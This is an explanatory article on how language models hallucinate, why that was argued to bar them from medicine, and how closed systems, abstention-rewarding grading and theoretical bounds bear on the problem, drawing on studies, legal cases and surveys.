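# Hallucination in language models: why it was thought to bar them from medicine, and how far closed systems reduce it

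## What hallucination is, and what makes a system closed

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. These models run chatbots such as ChatGPT, and companies have built them into tools that draft doctors' visit notes, summarize patient records and answer clinical questions. They also produce fluent sentences that are false. A model may give a dose for a drug that does not exist, or cite a trial that nobody ran, in the same tone it uses for true statements. Such errors are usually called hallucinations, and for some years they were a standard reason for keeping language models out of medicine.

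One response to hallucination is to close the system. The designer gives the model a chosen set of sources, such as medical guidelines or one patient's chart, and requires it to answer from those rather than from what it absorbed in training, or else decline. It is hard to judge how well this works without first defining hallucination and deciding what to divide the count by.

### How a model produces text

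A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, each a word or a fragment of a word. To produce the next token, the model takes all the text so far (the user's question plus what it has already written) and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. A three-hundred-word answer takes several hundred rounds.

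Suppose a language model is continuing an unfinished clinic note that ends "The patient is allergic to". The model will give "penicillin" a high probability because many notes continue that way. That high probability doesn't show that this patient is allergic to penicillin, and the model can write the word even if nothing earlier in the note mentions an allergy.

The probabilities come from training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the usual two stages. A model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of internet text, and further training then makes it more likely to give answers that human raters prefer. The first stage "optimizes plausibility, not correctness", as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the statements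 in this text aren't labeled true or false, and the model sees only examples of fluent language.

Plausible answers are often true, because training text repeats well-known facts many times, but some are false. Kalai and his coauthors asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund. None replied that it did not know.

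Newer models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and many can search the web. Both help reduce hallucination, but the model still generates its reasoning token by token, and it continues from search results as it does from any other text. The system doesn't check whether the answer is true unless a designer adds a step to do so.

### Hallucination, fabrication, misgrounding, omission

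Researchers do not agree on what "hallucination" means. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers with the word in the title from five leading conferences. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, and most did not distinguish such errors from answers in which the model expresses uncertainty. When the team surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, 23 agreed that researchers should make this distinction, and 4 reported having done so. The distinction matters to doctors because a confident error, unlike an expression of uncertainty, gives them no cue to check the answer.

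A *hallucination* is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source the model had to use. A model that admits it does not know is not hallucinating, even if it should have known. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) had physicians mark up model answers about published case records. One answer, for example, wrongly listed an irregular pulse among the patient's findings in the emergency department.

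A *fabrication* is a hallucination that invents something that does not exist, such as a paper, a test result or a hospital. A model fabricates if it supports a dosing recommendation by citing a trial that never took place. In an earlier survey that Kim, Gal and their coauthors cite, about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication" as the name for all hallucinations. Others prefer "confabulation", a clinical term for false accounts that patients produce to fill gaps in memory, with no intent to deceive. Anyone comparing two studies has to check which sense of "fabrication" each one uses.

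*Misgrounding* means citing a real source that does not support the statement attached to it. For example, an answer might say a drug is safe in pregnancy and link to a real guideline that covers only adults who are not pregnant. A reader who checks only that the link works and the guideline exists will miss the error.

An *omission* leaves out something important that the source contains. A chart summary that drops the patient's penicillin allergy is dangerous even if every sentence in it is true. Omissions need a separate count because a model can get a perfect hallucination score by writing very little. Kim, Jeong and their coauthors define medical hallucination more broadly, as any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content, which is broad enough to include misleading omissions.

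### False about the world, or absent from the text

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* has a name for each part of the definition above, false and unsupported. An *open-domain* hallucination is a confident false statement about the world, made without reference to any particular text. A *closed-domain* hallucination is something the model adds when it has been told to use only a given text. OpenAI's example is an article summary that includes information missing from the article.

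Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) show in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* how the two standards can give opposite verdicts. A model receives a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who studies summarization may call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering may not, because it is true. They argue that the verdict always depends on a reference, whether a document, a database or the world at large, and on a rule for which reference takes precedence when two conflict.

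The same split appears in medical charts. If a chart lists metformin, a common diabetes drug, but gives no diagnosis, a summary that says "type 2 diabetes" contains a closed-domain hallucination. The diagnosis may well be true, but the chart doesn't establish it, because doctors also prescribe metformin for other conditions. If the chart records an allergy the patient never had, a summary that repeats the mistake fully meets the closed-domain standard. Closing a system therefore changes the standard an answer has to meet, whether or not it changes how often the model is wrong. It also makes whoever maintains the sources partly responsible for the accuracy of the answers.

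Even once the reference is settled, researchers must decide how to treat statements that it neither confirms nor rules out. Summarization researchers separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which can't be verified from it. Liu and colleagues count a statement as a hallucination only if the reference shows it to be false, and mark unverifiable ones as unknown. Under that rule the diabetes line might not be counted, even though a hospital would want to know about it.

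*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a logical reason to expect closed-domain hallucinations to be easier to fix than open-domain ones: anyone who has the source text can compare an answer with it and throw out the mistakes. OpenAI's test results offer weaker support. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than its latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding open-domain hallucinations, and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones. But it ran the tests internally, used GPT-4 itself as one of the closed-domain graders, and measured the two kinds of error on different material.

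### From open to closed

Systems range from open to closed. In the most open design, called *open-ended generation*, the model accepts any question and answers using only the patterns it learned in training, which are stored in its parameters (the numbers inside the model). The answer comes with no source, so a reader who doubts it has to find something to check it against.

Web search gives the model pages to work from, which the reader can also open. But anyone can publish a web page, and the system's designer has not vetted the results.

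A curated *corpus*, the collection of documents that the system may search, removes that problem because a publisher or hospital chooses what goes in. Elsevier, a scientific publisher, says in *How does ClinicalKey AI manage hallucinations?* that its clinical product answers every question by finding relevant content in a curated library. The usual technique is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages and gives them to the model to answer from. The aim is *grounding*, tying each statement in the answer to a passage in a source.

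Some tools are narrower still and work from one patient's record. A program that summarizes a chart has to report what the chart contains, not determine the best treatment for heart failure. A clinician can compare the summary with the chart.

In the most closed systems, the model hardly writes anything. For example, a billing tool has to choose from an official list of diagnosis codes, or a chatbot for patients chooses among replies that clinicians wrote and approved in advance. Ordinary software can reject anything not on the list, so an invented code never gets through, though the model can still choose the wrong code.

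A model in a closed system still retains what it learned in training, and some of that can enter its answers even when it has been given a guideline to work from. The model can fail to follow an instruction to use only the supplied text, whereas it cannot bypass a software check against a fixed list. Closed designs also depend on *abstention*: if the sources don't contain the answer, the model should say so or decline to answer. Narrower sources cover fewer questions, so the model should abstain more often, which lowers the *response rate*, the share of questions that the system answers.

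"Closed" has another meaning in research on question answering, where a "closed-book" model has no sources at all. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) explains the term by analogy with exams, in which a system that can look things up is taking an open-book exam and a closed-book system has to rely on what it memorized. A closed-book model is therefore the most open design on the range above. Elsevier uses the same analogy when it calls ClinicalKey AI, a closed system, an "open book exam". *Context Generation Improves Open Domain Question Answering* (2022) uses both words for one task, describing closed-book systems as answering an "open-domain question".

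"Closed" can also mean proprietary. *HALoGEN* (2025), a set of hallucination tests, compares "open-source" with "closed" models, using "closed" for models whose parameters the developer has not released for download. Whether the parameters are released doesn't determine which sources a model may answer from. A hospital can build a closed system on a freely downloadable model, and a proprietary chatbot is still an open system if it answers from what it learned in training.

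### What to divide by

A *hallucination rate* is a fraction, and people who quote one often leave out the denominator. In an invented example, a hospital asks a system 20 questions, and it answers 10 and declines 10. Each answer contains 5 statements, for a total of 50. Three of these are hallucinations, two in one answer and one in another.

| Denominator | Calculation | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
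| Statements made | 3 of 50 | 6% |
| Answers given | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Questions asked | 2 of 20 | 10% |

All three figures are correct, but each can mislead. The rate per statement falls if the model pads its answers. Adding five true but useless sentences to each answer would lower it to 3% without removing any errors. The rate per question falls if the model declines more often, and would be zero if it refused all 20 questions. This rate therefore means little without the response rate (here 50%), and *HALoGEN* reports both. For a doctor about to act on an answer, the rate per answer is the closest to what matters, though it counts a trivial slip and a tenfold overdose equally.

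A model's error rate can depend on whether errors are counted per question asked or per answer given. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The older model was wrong nearly three times as often per question asked, but the gap was smaller per answer given, where the older model was wrong 76% of the time and the newer one 54%. Most of the improvement came from declining more questions, which is a real gain in safety, but the newer model was still wrong more often than right when it answered.

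Which of two models ranks higher can even depend on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of errors on real user questions, 12.7% of o3's claims were wrong, against 12.9% of GPT-4o's, but 22.0% of o3's responses contained at least one major error, against 20.6% of GPT-4o's. Error rates can also be calculated over only the questions that lie beyond what a model knows. By that measure, according to Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 was wrong almost nine times in ten on a test where it also had the highest accuracy yet recorded.

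Claims of improvement have the same gap. Liu and colleagues ask what a claim that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" measures. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a reduction of about 68% on medical, legal and financial prompts for an updated model, GPT-5.6 Sol. DataNorth's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* explains that the figure compares how often a response contained at least one factual error. Because the reduction is relative, it could be a fall from 50% to 16% or from 5% to 1.6%, and a hospital would treat those two models very differently.

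A hallucination rate depends as much on the choice of questions as on the denominator. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a rate per response on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and says this rate should be much higher than in ordinary use.

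## Why fabrication was thought to rule out medical use

The case against language models in medicine developed between late 2022 and early 2024, and it concerned models that companies have since replaced. An early episode involved Galactica, a language model for scientific tasks such as summarizing papers and solving equations. Meta, Facebook's parent company, opened a public demo of it in November 2022. Meta had trained it on 48 million scientific articles, according to *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*. Academics soon found that it attributed nonexistent papers to real researchers, Vice reported in *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible*. Michael Black, a Max Planck Institute director, complained that its answers were wrong or biased but "sounded right and authoritative". *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days*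 (2022) reports that the team paused the demo three days after announcing it.

Galactica was trained on text far more selective than the open web, but its generation was still open-ended and it fabricated, so choosing the training text carefully was evidently not enough to prevent this.

OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, and researchers began to count its fabrications. In April 2023 Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, had ChatGPT-3.5 write 30 short medical papers. They asked for at least three references in each, with the number that identifies every article in PubMed, the main index of medical research. Two researchers then searched three databases for all 115 references. They found that 54 (47%) did not exist, 53 (46%) were real papers with wrong details, and 8 (7%) were correct.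 The model got most of the PubMed numbers wrong, which reduced the number of fully correct references but doesn't explain the 54 nonexistent papers. Athaluri, Manthena and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Reality*, had reported a much lower fabricated share, 16%. Bhattacharyya's team did not check the medical statements in the papers, so its count doesn't measure the accuracy of ChatGPT's medical advice.

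In May 2023 the World Health Organization (WHO) warned that a model's answers can look authoritative and be completely wrong, and it asked for clear evidence of benefit before widespread routine use. Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulation at TU Dresden, and his coauthors went further that year in *Nature Medicine*. They argued that language models become medical devices once they enter medical decision-making, according to their summary for the Digital Medicine Society's *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (2023). MEDICA, a medical trade fair, quoted Gilbert calling chatbots "unsafe tools when it comes to medical advice". Neither Gilbert nor WHO proposed a permanent ban. According to TU Dresden's *Dangerous chatbots*, Gilbert wanted better accuracy, and proof of safety and clinical benefit that satisfied regulators.

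These warnings rest on five claims, some of which could hold even if others fail: errors can do grave harm; fluent errors are hard to spot; a system that answers any question cannot be validated for a specific purpose; nobody is clearly accountable; and checking every answer cancels the time saved.

### Errors can do grave harm

*Warning* describes asking ChatGPT in April 2023 for treatments for hyperprolinemia type II, a rare inherited disorder, with full citations. One answer recommended up to 200 milligrams of vitamin B6 per kilogram of body weight a day and gave a plausible citation. For a 20-kilogram child, that is 4 grams a day, and prolonged high doses of vitamin B6 can damage nerves. Few parents know enough to question such a dose, and most doctors will never have treated the disease.

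This is a possible harm, though, as are those in WHO's statement about what hasty adoption "could" do. Neither that statement nor the reference count includes an injured patient. Medicine also accepts drugs and operations that sometimes kill, once trials have shown that the benefit is worth the risk. A tool that could make serious errors therefore needs stronger evidence, but the seriousness of those errors doesn't determine whether it can meet that standard. How serious an error is also depends on the task. An invented dose may poison someone, while an invented sentence in an insurance letter is more likely to delay a payment.

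### Fluent errors are hard to spot

Even early supporters of the technology warned about fabrication. In *Benefits, Limits, and Risks of GPT-4 as an AI Chatbot for Medicine*, Lee, Bubeck and Petro (2023) introduced the model to readers of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and warned that a chatbot can state a falsehood so convincingly that the person asking believes it. They worked for Microsoft and Nuance, which sells software for recording doctors' visits, and they acknowledged their bias. Some falsehoods were easy to catch, as when a prerelease version of GPT-4 was asked how it had learned so much about a diabetes drug and replied that it had a master's degree in public health.

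GPT-4 wrote a visit note from the transcript of an appointment with a 20-year-old who had anorexia, and the note gave her body-mass index as 14.8. The transcript contains her height but not her weight, so the figure was invented. Lee and his coauthors pointed this out, and GPT-4 also identified the error when they asked it in a separate session to check the note.

Their published transcript shows a worse error that the article does not mention. When the clinician asks the patient whether she feels suicidal, she replies that she is busy and not concerned about happiness, and never answers the question. The note records that she "denies feeling suicidal". GPT-4's check missed that sentence, which remained in the revised note. The correction of the body-mass index was also slightly wrong. When the clinician supplied a weight of 87 pounds, the model kept its invented figure of 14.8, although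 her weight and height give 14.5. The difference would not change her treatment, but the model now presented the invented figure as calculated from real measurements. Lee and his coauthors reported that the version of GPT-4 released in March 2023 no longer produced the hallucinations they had highlighted.

Doctors checking for errors do not always find the same ones. When seven medically trained annotators marked up model answers for Kim, Jeong and colleagues, their labels for the type of hallucination overlapped by an average of only 0.27 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). One annotator objected that a patient timeline left out earlier stomach surgery, while two others objected to how it placed clinic visits in time.

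Fabrication is easier to check in law, because every published court decision has a citation that anyone can look up. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline after a serving cart hit his knee. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, did the research with ChatGPT, and the resulting brief relied on decisions that did not exist. Judge Kevin Castel recounts in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) that Schwartz searched for the full text of one of them, "Varghese", failed to find it and still put it before the court. Schwartz supposed that it might be unpublished or hard to get, and testified that he "just never thought it could be made up".

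Castel called the fake opinion's legal analysis "gibberish". The opinion begins with a claim over a passenger's death and then turns to a different man whom an airline had refused to board. Its citation, docket number and named judges made it look real. A lookup was enough to expose it, but Schwartz didn't conclude that the case was fake when his own search failed to find it. Some fabrications are therefore easy to detect with a check that an unsuspecting reader has little reason to make.

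### A system that answers anything cannot be validated

The developer of a medical tool validates it by specifying who will use it, on which patients and for what task, and then measuring its errors on a sample of such cases. Suppose a tool makes no serious error in 300 cases drawn at random from its intended work. Solving (1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 1%, so the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 1%. That result holds only for the kind of case in the sample, and nobody can draw a random sample from everything a person might ask a chatbot. Lee and colleagues observed that earlier clinical AI had "a precisely defined operating envelope", and they left open how to evaluate a general tool like GPT-4.

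In the reference count, the share of references that did not exist varied widely by topic. It was 1 in 10 for papers on immunology and 9 in 12 for papers on lung disease, and it was 34% when the prompt asked about recent advances and 66% when it asked about healthcare disparities. The groups were small, but a hospital that had tested only immunology would have been far too confident. The product also changes. Lee and his coauthors expected GPT-4 to be revised almost constantly, and warned that its behavior might get worse as well as better.

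Doctors also answer all sorts of questions, and society licenses them partly on the basis of an exam. An exam score is informative about a person because other qualities usually come with it. For example, a graduate who can pass does not normally invent a degree when asked where she studied. GPT-4 answered more than 90% of practice questions for the US medical licensing exam correctly but also invented a degree, so its score gave less assurance about how it would behave outside the exam.

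This claim holds for an open chatbot but weakens as the task narrows. If a tool only writes visit notes, a tester can define the population of visits and draw a sample from it. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, also considered a model's purpose. In *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), it judged that a model adapted or marketed for medical use would probably count as a device, while a general model whose developer makes no medical claim probably would not. So the chatbots that were hardest to validate were also the least likely to need approval.

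### Nobody is clearly accountable

Castel held the lawyers responsible for the fake cases in *Mata v. Avianca*. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but existing rules make lawyers answer for the accuracy of what they file. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, his colleague Peter LoDuca, who had signed the brief after reading it for style, and their firm. He also required them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions. He punished them for bad faith as well as carelessness, because the lawyers had stood by the cases after the court questioned them.

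A doctor who signs a note that a model drafted is in a similar position, so for professionals the claim is overstated. But the two cases differ in who checks the work. Avianca's lawyers had a strong incentive to look up the cases cited against the airline, and they reported within two weeks that they could not find most of them, whereas no opposing party reads a patient's chart. Making the doctor responsible gives her a motive to find errors but doesn't make them easier to find.

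Accountability is least clear when no professional signs anything, as when a patient consults a chatbot alone, and when an injured person wants to hold the developer responsible. Kim, Jeong and colleagues noted in 2025 that courts had barely tested existing law on harm from medical AI. An article from the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard Law School argues that OpenAI cannot keep ChatGPT Health outside medical device regulation merely by stating that the service is not for diagnosis.

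### Checking every answer cancels the time saved

Whether this is true depends on how long each check takes. Suppose a doctor needs 30 minutes to write a summary with ten references, and a model drafts one in a minute. If she needs four minutes to find and read each reference, the whole job takes 41 minutes, which is longer than writing the summary herself. If each reference opens at the passage that supports the statement and takes 30 seconds to read, the job takes six minutes. Early chatbots resembled the first case or were worse, because a doctor searching for a paper that does not exist can't tell when to stop.

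Lee and colleagues asked how much fact-checking a reader would have to do beyond ordinary proofreading, and they hoped that GPT-4 could do some of it. But in their own example, GPT-4's check found the invented body-mass index and missed the invented denial of suicidal feelings.

When a user doesn't check a model's output, other people bear the consequences. In *Mata*, the airline's lawyers listed seven decisions they could not locate, the court ran its own search, and the clerk of a federal appeals court confirmed that "Varghese" was not one of its rulings. Judge Castel counted the opposing party's wasted time and money among the harms. In a hospital, an unchecked fabrication could affect the next doctor to read the chart, or the patient.

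### Clinicians and search engines also err

Defenders of the technology fairly replied that people make mistakes too, as do the web pages that patients and doctors already consult. A standard of zero errors would rule out physicians. But a useful comparison requires measuring both sides in the same way, and the figures available from 2023 did not allow that. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite earlier studies in which between 4% and 48% of citations in journals were inaccurate, compared with 93% of ChatGPT's. The journal figures describe published research, while ChatGPT was writing short pieces for the public. The errors also differ in kind, because a reader can usually find a real paper despite a wrong page number but cannot find a paper that was never written.

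A useful comparison would give the same cases to two groups of clinicians, both with their usual search engines and reference books, and one with the model as well. It would count the errors left in each group's final decisions, weight them by severity, and record the time each group took. Comparing a model alone with a doctor alone instead tests whether the model could replace the doctor.

Even equal error rates might not mean equal risk, because one doctor's mistaken belief affects that doctor's patients, while a popular model can repeat the same mistake in many hospitals. Unlike a chatbot's answer, a conventional search result shows who published the page, which gives the reader some basis for judging it. Neither Lee and his coauthors nor Bhattacharyya's team ran a comparison of this kind, and in 2023 the reply was about as untested as the objection.

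### What users reported, and how far use spread

Between September and December 2024, Kim, Jeong and colleagues ran an online survey of 75 people who worked with these tools, 70 of whom completed the questionnaire. They reported that 91.8% had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% considered them capable of harming patients. The abstract describes the 70 as clinicians, but only 23 of the 75 participants were physicians. Another 29 were medical researchers, and most of the rest were data analysts or engineers.

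The percentages do not fit 70 people either, since 64 of 70 is 91.4% and 65 of 70 is 92.9%. The 91.8% would fit 56 of the 61 people who answered a question about how often the tools were correct, but the main text gives the number who had encountered hallucinations as 37. The 84.7% matches the 50 of 59 people who rated the impact of hallucinations above 1 ("no impact") on a scale of 1 to 5. If the figure comes from that question, it includes 22 people who rated the impact as low and only 7 who rated it high or very high.

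Even if its counts were clean, the survey would have limited use. It can establish that people who use these tools for medical and scientific work encounter hallucinations, and suggest in which tasks, since respondents mentioned literature reviews 38 times, diagnosis 15 times and summaries of patient records 4 times. It cannot measure how often answers are wrong. If a tool hallucinates once in a thousand answers, someone who asks it ten questions every working day, about 2,500 a year, has a 92% chance of receiving at least one hallucination that year. A far worse tool would produce much the same survey result. The respondents were also not a random sample, so their answers cannot be taken to represent doctors in general, and their opinion that an error could harm a patient does not show that any patient was harmed.

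The same people kept using the tools, 40 of the 75 daily. Thirty expressed high trust in the output, and 12 expressed low trust. When asked how they dealt with hallucinations, 51 respondents, or 85%, said they checked against outside sources.

Use also spread among doctors more widely. In American Medical Association surveys, the share of US physicians using AI at work rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024, though those figures cover all kinds of AI, not only language models. The underlying worry remained. In February 2026, a team at Mount Sinai, a New York medical school and hospital system, reported that nine leading language models could still repeat false medical claims placed in realistic hospital notes.

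## Theory: why models guess, and what closing the system changes

Critics in 2023 knew that chatbots fabricated information, but they could not tell whether better models would stop. Computer scientists have since proved several theorems that bear on the question. Some show that a model trained only to predict text must make errors at a certain rate, but they do not rule out a system that answers a limited set of questions correctly and declines all others.

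### Facts that appear only once

The basic result comes from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala. It concerns *arbitrary facts*, which nobody can work out from a rule or from other facts. Birthdays are arbitrary because knowing a million of them does not help a model predict the next one, whereas it can work out new sums once it has learned to add.

The result also assumes that the model is *calibrated*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, if the statements it generates with a given probability occur with about that probability, on average, in text like its training data. Pretraining, the first stage of training, pushes a model toward calibration because, if the model gives some group of statements too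 much probability overall, scaling that probability down improves its predictions.

Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model makes false statements about arbitrary facts at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of such facts that appear exactly once in its training data.

Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, all true, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in it. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing puts the chance that one more birthday statement from the same sources concerns someone new at about 20%. To see why, imagine removing one of the 100 million statements at random. There is a 20% chance that the remaining data has no record of that person's birthday. An additional statement is in much the same position as the removed one, so it has about the same chance of concerning someone new.

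A calibrated model reproduces these proportions, so about 20% of the birthdays it states belong to people missing from its training data. It can only guess these birthdays, and a guess among 365 dates is wrong 364 times in 365. About 19.9% of all its birthday statements are therefore false, even though the training data contains no errors.

More training data does not necessarily reduce hallucination. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the share of items appearing only once stays about constant as the collection grows. *Innovation* (2026), which extends their result with new lower bounds, notes that one version of the original bound becomes uninformative once the training set is large enough. Kalai and Vempala avoid this problem by also assuming that all unseen facts are, on average, equally likely to come up.

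Models are more reliable on facts that appear many times in their training data, and they rarely get a country's capital wrong. In medicine, the usual dose of a common drug appears in many documents, the dose for a very rare disorder appears in few, and a particular patient's allergy probably appears in none that the model has seen. On this theory, even a very good model can only guess at the allergy without the patient's chart.

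The theorem does not explain the invented references that Bhattacharyya's team counted. A published article usually appears in several places, such as indexes, its authors' web pages and other articles' reference lists. Kalai and Vempala therefore found no statistical reason why a model must invent references. They suggested that models might do so because of limited capacity, since a model has to store article titles in its parameters along with everything else it learns. If so, letting the model consult a database of facts while it answers should help, even if the database contains nothing beyond the training data.

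### From generating statements to classifying them

In September 2025, OpenAI published a more general argument in a paper by Kalai, Vempala, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang. It covers models that respond to questions and can answer "I don't know". Its central idea is that generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognizing them.

Take all the plausible statements on some subject and divide them into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. Then build a test. Half of its items are valid statements, which appear as often as they do in the training text, and half are errors, all equally likely. The task is to label each item valid or invalid. Any language model can do this, because it assigns every statement a probability. If that probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, the statement gets the label "valid", and otherwise "invalid". The theorem is:

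err ≥ 2 × mis − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

- **err** is the probability that a statement the model generates is an error.
- **mis** is the share of test items that the model mislabels.
- **|*V*|/|*E*|** is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- ***δ*** measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates statements above the 1/|*E*| threshold and how often those same statements occur in the training text.

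The proof treats the two kinds of mislabeling separately. Each false statement that the model labels valid makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|*E*|, so it adds more than twice as much to err as to mis.

Now suppose the model labels some true statements invalid, meaning it gives each of them very little probability. In a calibrated model, all the statements below the threshold together receive about as much probability as they have in the training text. The valid ones together receive at most |*V*|/|*E*|, because each receives no more than 1/|*E*|, and the rest goes to errors.

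The birthday result follows from this theorem. For people missing from the training data, the model cannot tell true dates from false ones, so it mislabels half the items. If such people account for 20% of birthday statements, mis is at least about 10%, and doubling it gives 20% again.

For arbitrary facts, the OpenAI paper also works out the correction terms. With *N* training statements, of which a share *s* appear once, err is at least *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*, with 99% probability. Here |*E*| is 364, the number of wrong dates per person, and 2 is the number of valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". For 100 million statements and *s* = 0.20, the minimum is about 18%, less *δ*. The paper also describes a perfectly calibrated model that would err about 20% of the time, so no proof could raise the minimum much. For a corpus of only 1,000 statements, the square-root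 term would exceed 2, so the minimum would be negative and the theorem would not constrain the error rate.

The same theorem covers errors unrelated to rare facts. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. It processes the word as a few tokens rather than individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word and correctly counted one D. Falsehoods in the training text and questions unlike any in it also cause errors.

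### Why later training leaves some guessing in place

All this applies to a model fresh from pretraining. Later training reduces hallucination, which is possible because it doesn't have to keep the model as well calibrated. In the birthday example, a model could answer "I don't know" whenever the person was missing from its training data. It would then make no errors, *δ* would be about 0.20, and the lower bound would disappear.

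Models still guess, and Kalai and his coauthors attribute this to how developers grade them. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A blind guess at a birthday then has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is always the better strategy. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one, WildBench, gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods. On SimpleQA, o4-mini ranks slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini by accuracy alone, despite its far higher error rate.

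The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much of today's hallucination comes from grading. To measure that, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. In their experiment, Kalai's team instead changed the instructions given to models that were already trained.

### A scoring rule that rewards abstention

The proposed remedy is to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. The examiner picks a confidence threshold *t* between 0 and 1. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −*t*/(1 − *t*).

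Suppose the model has probability *p* of being right. Its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering improves the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. With *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 0.9/0.1 = 9 points.

| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
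|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 | Answer |
| 90% | 0.90 − 0.10 × 9 = 0 | No difference |
| 80% | 0.80 − 0.20 × 9 = −1 | Abstain |

Ordinary grading corresponds to *t* = 0. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3, although the 2025 paper misprints it as 2.

In the revised version, published in *Nature* in 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried the rule on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the SimpleQA questions. They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucination: having the model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this method lowered every model's accuracy (Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 71% to 61%), so a developer who cared about accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point, the method raised every model's score.

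The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. Without the double-answer method, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than a program that always replied "I don't know". SimpleQA asks about obscure facts, so these scores don't carry over to routine clinical questions. But they suggest that a hospital could not have relied on an instruction such as "answer only if you are 90% sure" with those models.

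The right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do. Someone who thinks a wrong dose does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good should set *t* at 0.99. But the rule treats all errors on a question alike, whether trivial or dangerous.

### The argument that hallucination is inevitable

The results so far concern models trained in a particular way. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) claims more broadly that no computable language model can be free of hallucination as a general problem solver, whatever its design or training data. The proof uses diagonalization, a method Georg Cantor devised to compare infinite sets.

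List every possible model down the side of a table and every possible question along the top, and fill in the answers. Then define a "truth" that differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second question, and so on. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, the table might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
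| Model A | **yes** | yes | no |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | no | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

Every model on the list is wrong at least once, even if the list is infinite. A second construction makes the correct answer to each question differ from the answers of all the models listed up to that point, so each model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

The proof's definition of truth limits what it shows about medicine, because it makes the truth depend on the models' answers, and the correct dose of a drug does not depend on them. The theorem shows that every model fails to match some set of correct answers, but it leaves open whether clinical facts form such a set. Xu and colleagues name some problems that current models cannot solve, such as listing every string of a given length, which takes more computing time than the models have, but few questions on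 a hospital ward resemble these.

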